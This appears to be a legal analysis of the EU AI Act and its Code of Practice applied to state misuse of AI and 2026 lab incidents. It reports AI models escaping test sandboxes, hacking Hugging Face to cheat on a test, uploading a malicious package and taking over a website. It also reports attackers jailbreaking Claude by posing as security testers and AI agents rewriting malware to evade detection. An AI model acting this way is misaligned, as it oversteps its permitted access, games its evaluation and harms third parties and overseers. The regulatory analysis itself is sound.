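A state can use a model for an attack without stealing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

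Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting login details that did not work.

The attackers had got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. After detecting them, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims, and it later improved its detection tools. It did not explain publicly how it had linked the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

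In a later, better-documented Russian case, Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The attackers stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the programs until they evaded detection.

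Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the Russian link as suspected. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group, and notes that Microsoft had described one of the attackers' methods in July 2026. The operation clearly threatened public security in the Treaty sense, since it targeted European governments and military suppliers.

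### What the provider had to do before and after

The Code makes no exception for states when it deals with misuse. The cyber risk that providers must assess refers to "malicious actors" of any kind. When testing its model, a provider must also be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the attackers in its risk scenarios, including a state's hackers if a scenario involves them.

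Before release, a provider therefore had to consider whether a state could use its model for large, sophisticated attacks, and to add safeguards that could withstand attempts to trick the model. A successful attack does not prove that the provider broke the rules, because the Code requires providers to keep risk acceptable, not to prevent all misuse. But pretending to be a security tester is an obvious trick, so the Commission could reasonably ask whether a provider had tested its safeguards against someone who kept up that pretence across thousands of requests.

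Anthropic's legal position in September 2025 depended partly on whether it had released the model before August 2025, because models released earlier had two more years to comply. Either way, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties.

After release, a signatory must monitor how people use the model. If an incident undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, it must reassess the risk and update its report to the AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must normally send a first incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Banning the attackers' accounts is not enough if they could use the same method from new accounts.

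The 2025 case also made AI-run espionage reasonably foreseeable to other providers. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same highly automated approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Providers releasing models now therefore cannot dismiss the risk as speculation.

The definition of systemic risk requires that a risk be "specific to" the most advanced models. A signatory cannot use this requirement to exclude large-scale cyberattacks, because the Code makes them a mandatory risk. Another provider might argue that the requirement is not met, since Anthropic found cyberattacks that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This argument is weak, because a stronger model could make the same attack faster or more likely to succeed.

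Foreign states can also attack through persuasion. Anthropic linked one influence operation with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. The operator ran about 300 fake social media accounts as a network and compiled files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. Harmful manipulation is another risk that the Code requires companies to assess, and it includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations.

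A provider can only stop misuse it can see. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. This limits what one company can achieve, but is also a reason to place the same duties on all the leading providers.

### A Member State that misuses a model

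If an EU country's intelligence service used a commercial model to compile files on opposition journalists, it would probably claim that the exclusion covers its work. Under the Court's strict reading of similar exclusions, the service would need a genuine national security purpose, which watching the government's critics is not.

The provider has the same duty whether or not the exclusion applies, because the definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm without specifying who must cause it. The Code's glossary also defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", with no exception for governments.

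It is harder to decide whether abuse by a state is a systemic risk. The Code lists "risks from concentration of power" among the examples signatories must draw on when listing possible risks. It does not define the phrase, which could mean a government that escapes democratic control, a company that dominates the economy, or an AI developer that gains power over both. The wording does not exclude a Member State's government.

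However, concentration of power is not one of the four mandatory risks. A signatory must consider it, but can then conclude that its model does not create a systemic risk of this kind.

Anthropic's 2026 report offers some evidence that AI can concentrate a state's power. The surveillance operations it describes involved actors from countries including China, Iran and Mali, and none involved an EU government. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, the component that writes a file on any phone number did not require a warrant. In China, an office that collected intelligence on religious groups had replaced several teams of analysts with an AI assistant.

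Surveillance on that scale used to require many engineers and analysts, some of whom might have objected or told the press. A government that needs only one consultant is freer to act against its own population. An advanced model could provide the same help to any government that can buy access, so the risk could plausibly spread at scale, as the definition of systemic risk requires.

The Malian case also shows why a provider might reject the systemic-risk label. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but not shut the platform down. If less advanced models can do the surveillance, the danger may not be specific to the most advanced ones. But building the platform was probably the harder part, and Claude did most of that engineering.

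The table applies the rules to four ways a Member State could use a commercial model.

| Use by a Member State | Does the Act cover the state's own use? | Must the provider consider it as a possible systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence service looks for a terrorist cell | No | Only if the model could cause wider harm, such as mass infringements of privacy |
| The intelligence service compiles files on opposition journalists | Yes, unless it has a genuine national security purpose | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights and from concentration of power |
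| The government uses deceptive AI messages to influence an election | Yes | Yes, because harmful manipulation is mandatory |
| The army uses the model to choose targets in a war | No | Possibly, but the Code does not list conventional targeting |

For the first three uses, the provider gets more guidance from the Code's other examples of risk, such as those to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, than from "concentration of power". War is different because the legislature preferred to leave military AI to international law. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons development, and the company banned a group in Russia that was building a drone swarm able to select human targets and order detonation without a person's approval. Anthropic was enforcing a contract, and the AI Act did not clearly require the ban.

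If the Act requires a provider to guard against abuses by a government's security services, the government could object that the Act indirectly controls those services. The objection is weak when the provider sets general conditions for all its customers, because the state can buy another model or train its own. It would be much stronger if the Commission ordered a provider to block a particular intelligence service, because the state could then rely on the first sentence of Article 2(3).

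### Should companies have to defend themselves against states?

There is a good case for leaving state attackers to intelligence services. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, which no private company can be expected to repel. Intelligence services may know what a hostile state is planning, while a company sees only what happens on its own networks. Thiergart and colleagues, who want companies to reach SL5, doubt that private background checks are enough to find a state's spies. They think companies may need government help or new legal powers to vet their staff.

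Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to secure hardware, software, staff and buildings. This would make the US government, which has the means to do the work, responsible for it. In the EU, that responsibility would fall largely to the Member States.

But governments cannot protect against these threats without the companies' help. A developer decides who can open the files, which computers it buys and how it designs its data centres. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and warn that companies cannot add some of the necessary protections at short notice. For instance, new security features in AI chips take years to develop. A company also has too little reason to pay for the best protection, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft and the public would suffer from any attack that follows.

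Another reason for the EU to bind companies is that most of the leading developers are American, and a European intelligence service cannot guard a data centre in Texas. An American programme would protect the developers' models according to American priorities. But the Act can bind these developers because they sell in Europe.

The case for binding companies is even stronger for misuse, because a provider can see what customers ask its model to do before any government can. Anthropic also reports that an attacker's sophistication no longer shows whether a state is involved. One Chinese-speaking group that spied on foreign governments included two undergraduates. If AI lets a few people do work that once needed a state's resources, a company that prepares only for ordinary criminals will also be unprepared for some non-state attackers.

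It is most reasonable for companies to be fully responsible for assessing misuse by states and to share responsibility with governments for preventing theft. The Code allows for this, but if a company expects a state to try to steal its model and knows it could not prevent the theft, it would have to justify treating the risk as acceptable. The Commission would need to examine that justification closely, especially if the Security Goal leaves out targeted attacks by states.

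## Who responds to an incident, and what can be kept secret?

The AI Office deals with the company behind a model, national cyber teams help the victims of an attack, and police and security services investigate under national law. After AI models broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but by early December it had not opened formal proceedings against either. EU law gives companies little right to keep information from the Commission, but the Code lets a company black out parts of a report on its model when a national security law requires it, even if the law is not European.

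### Who does what

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission act against a provider in stages. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers.

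The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, adds procedural rules on the technical means of access, the choice of experts, and a company's right to see the file and reply to preliminary findings.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, a simple majority of the panel can send a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to use its powers.

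Getting an intruder out of a victim's network falls under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, not under any of these powers. The directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. An organisation must warn its national computer security incident response team, or another national authority, within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The response team can advise on containing the attack.

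NIS2 has broader exclusions than the AI Act. It does not apply to public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. It also does not oblige anyone to supply information if disclosure would harm a Member State's essential interests in national security, public security or defence. The AI Act's exclusion mentions only national security, defence and military purposes.

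Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into a European power company's network. Several bodies would then act at once.

| Who | What they do | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|
| The power company | Warns the national incident team within 24 hours | NIS2 |
| The incident team | Helps to contain the attack | NIS2 |
| The model's provider | Reports to the AI Office within two or five days, depending on the damage | AI Act and the Code |
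| The AI Office | Asks what went wrong and can require changes to the model | AI Act |
| Police and security services | Investigate who was responsible and whether a foreign state was involved | National law |

The power company's 24-hour deadline starts when it learns of the incident, while the provider's deadline under the Code starts when it learns that its model was involved. If the provider noticed the escape before the victim noticed the attack, the AI Office could hear of the attack before the national incident team did. The provider must inform national authorities only "as appropriate", so a quick response may depend on the AI Office passing the warning on.

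### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models reached the internet using a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists yet. They then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking. Such flaws used to be expensive. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the grey-market price of a major vulnerability at more than €1 million, whereas an AI model needs only computing power to find one.

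Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

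OpenAI's models thus found their own way out, while Anthropic's could reach the internet because of a human mistake. The difference affects what to fix, but both cases raise the question of whether the company had assessed the risk properly.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

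In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German website. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report and said "we have seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

The national security exclusion does not apply to these cases, because the companies were not working exclusively for an army or an intelligence service. A break-in at a software platform is probably not a threat to public security in the Treaty sense, though the same failure in a hospital network or a defence ministry could be. The AI Office does not have to decide this, because the Code lists loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

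### What the Commission has asked

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It first used those powers in late August, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

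The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

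On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the incidents. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists two further subjects: whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.

The Commission asked more questions in November, according to a report by the news service Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

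On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not yet found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so the timing could change.

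The Commission's public statements have been harsher than its formal steps. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with actual incidents.

Timing would also complicate a fine, at least in the Hugging Face case. The models broke out in July, but the Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August, and EU law generally does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied since August 2025, so the conduct was already unlawful and only the means of enforcement was new. It could also avoid the dispute by relying on what the companies have done since 2 August, including how fully they answered its questions.

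### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model reaches the market. The summer's incidents all happened during tests, so lawyers questioned in October whether the Act applied to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

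The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model goes on sale, so it does not apply if a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU. The separate exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) does not apply either, because it requires research to be the model's only purpose.

It is less clear how the rules apply when a model escapes before its release and the company sells it later. Article 55 requires the provider to assess risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. By the time of release, the provider knows that the model broke out of a test, so a risk assessment that ignored this would be seriously incomplete. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

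The Code supports that reading. Signatories recognise that they should assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. They must also take account of "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss undermines the reasons for considering a risk acceptable, the signatory may have to update its report to the AI Office.

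A weaker argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models did end up in real systems, but *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An unintended escape does not resemble that kind of planned exercise.

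If a company never releases the model, the Commission has little basis to act under the model rules unless internal use counts as placing it on the market. Article 2(8) still requires the company's testing to comply with other law. National laws against hacking apply, though prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in. Data protection law also applies if the model copied personal data.

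Under the Act, the Commission therefore has a reasonable case against a provider over how it prepared its model for the market, but would find it much harder to fine the provider for the test itself.

### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines as incidents that lead to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

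Public security is missing from this list, although it is one of the five interests in the definition of systemic risk. Suppose a model helps someone copy defence plans from a ministry. Nobody is hurt, the ministry's computers keep working, and the ministry still has the plans. The provider had to consider this danger before release, but it could argue that the theft is not a serious incident under the Act. Its argument would be weaker if the thief also took staff records, because that could infringe the right to data protection.

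The definition also refers to an incident or malfunction "of an AI system", which fits models badly. The Code solves this with a test of whether the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. It also adds a category for cybersecurity.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Named in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
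| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The cybersecurity category fills much of the gap left by public security. The theft of defence plans would count if the breach was serious, even without a blackout or an injury. A cyberattack that caused a three-hour power cut would still fall under the five-day rule, even though the power cut itself may not be "irreversible". A forged message that caused a diplomatic crisis would probably remain outside both lists.

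Signatories probably cannot ignore breaches that cause none of the results in Article 3(49), because they agreed to a separate deadline for such breaches, which would otherwise have little purpose. A signatory might still object that the Code cannot widen a statutory term, and that such a breach may not be a "serious incident" because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing meaning. A provider that has not signed could use this objection more effectively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack anyway, so the reports on that incident do not show whether the objection would have worked.

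The first report must describe the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the signatory's response. The analysis of causes can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a signatory not to report.

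### What may a company black out?

Companies send the AI Office two main kinds of report under the European Commission's Code, each with different secrecy rules. A Model Report describes a model and its risks. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market, or shortly afterwards if the company first sends an interim version. Under Measure 7.7, the company must provide the full text, except where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require redactions.

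The clause does not mention Member States, so it can cover American or Chinese law. Suppose a US agency lets an American developer test its model against secret information about nuclear weapons, and then classifies the results. US law would prevent the developer from sending them to the AI Office. The developer could redact them without breaking the Code, and the Office would lack the best evidence on one of the four mandatory risks.

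The clause permits a redaction only if a law that applies to the company requires it. A company cannot remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing or a government would prefer secrecy. But Measure 7.7 does not oblige the company to name the law or describe what it removed, so these conditions are difficult to check unless the AI Office asks.

The proxy tests in Measure 3.2, which stand in for secret material, are a partial solution. A developer can send the results to the AI Office, but the office cannot tell how well the tests substitute for that material without access to it.

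Measure 9.2 is stricter about incident reports, which a signatory may redact only as far as necessary to comply with other EU law, such as the rules on victims' personal data. If a signatory's model caused an incident on a classified American network, and the incident also affected Europe, the signatory could not cite US secrecy law under the Code as a reason to leave out the details. It might then have to break either its commitment under the Code or US law.

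The drafters did not explain why they treated the two reports differently. Demanding more information after an incident makes some sense, because other people may still be in danger. But a Model Report is supposed to prevent incidents, and leaving information out of it could hide a danger until it is too late.

The public learns less than the AI Office because companies can leave sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken their safeguards, out of the summaries they publish under Measure 10.2.

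### Secrecy under the Act and the Treaty

Article 78 of the Act protects information after the authorities receive it. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, protect public and national security interests, and respect the classification of information under EU or national law. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Members of the Scientific Panel have also signed declarations of confidentiality.

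A company can therefore object that a request goes beyond what the Commission needs. It cannot refuse just because the information is secret, since Article 78 exists so that companies can hand over secrets safely. A company might still worry about leaks, because detailed test results on biological weapons would be valuable to an attacker. That is a good reason to let officials inspect the most dangerous material on the company's own computers instead of sending them copies.

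Article 346(1)(a) TFEU allows only Member States to withhold information on security grounds. If Mistral tuned a model for the French armed forces, France could refuse to give the Commission classified details of that work. Mistral itself could not invoke the article, but it could say that French law forbids disclosure and leave the government to defend the refusal. Neither the United States nor an American company acting on its orders can invoke Article 346. The Code therefore accepts secrecy laws that the Treaty does not protect.

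### Can the Code limit the Commission's powers?

A voluntary code cannot take away powers that the Act gives the Commission. Measure 7.7 determines what a signatory must send without being asked. If a redaction hides something important, the Commission can demand the missing information under Article 91, which contains no exception for foreign secrecy laws.

The Code still matters for penalties, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that had followed Measure 7.7 could argue that it acted in good faith and that the Commission had accepted the clause when it approved the Code. This would be a strong argument against a fine for the original redaction, but a weaker one once the Commission had made a specific request, because the company would then know that the redacted report was not enough.

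A fine would not release the company from American law, so the company might pay it or leave the European market. It would be more practical for the Commission to have its own experts evaluate the model. The Commission does not need an agency's classified results if those experts can find out what the model can do.

Even access for an evaluation may depend on another government. The Act gives the Commission the right to demand access, but a US export restriction could still stop a company from granting it. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic on 14 July 2026 about US control over access to the most advanced models. The Commission had already spent months seeking access to Mythos, and its officials planned to visit San Francisco in May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks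 With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Regnier said that the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

### How much can the AI Office check?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes slightly higher figures from Virkkunen, who told the Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

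In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code thought that the safety unit needed 100 people and that the Commission should pay technical staff much more than usual. They expected 5 to 15 companies to have the systemic-risk duties. With 36 staff, the unit would have about two to seven people for each company, and any incident would add to their work.

A unit of this size can read Model Reports closely, hire outside experts and run its own tests on a few important models. Signatories must include in these reports at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and send many more if the AI Office asks. The samples would let an official notice, for example, that a model had refused to answer in a test meant to measure its full abilities.

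It is much harder to discover what a company has left out. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for searches of a developer's offices, and an official who tests a finished model learns little about what happened during its development. In its November questions, for example, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

Critics want the Commission to do more. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for a way to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology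 companies, had complained that Europe's response to the first break-in was "silence".

The Commission prefers to begin with cooperation. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). A good argument for this is that a small office depends on companies to report problems quickly, and a company that expects punishment for every report may look for reasons not to send one. The complaint about silence is also out of date, given the requests since August.

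The critics are still right about verification, because cooperation works only if a company believes that the AI Office could discover a false or incomplete answer. Evaluating one of the models involved in the break-ins would be a better test of that than another round of questions. Since August, the Commission has had the power to order such an evaluation.
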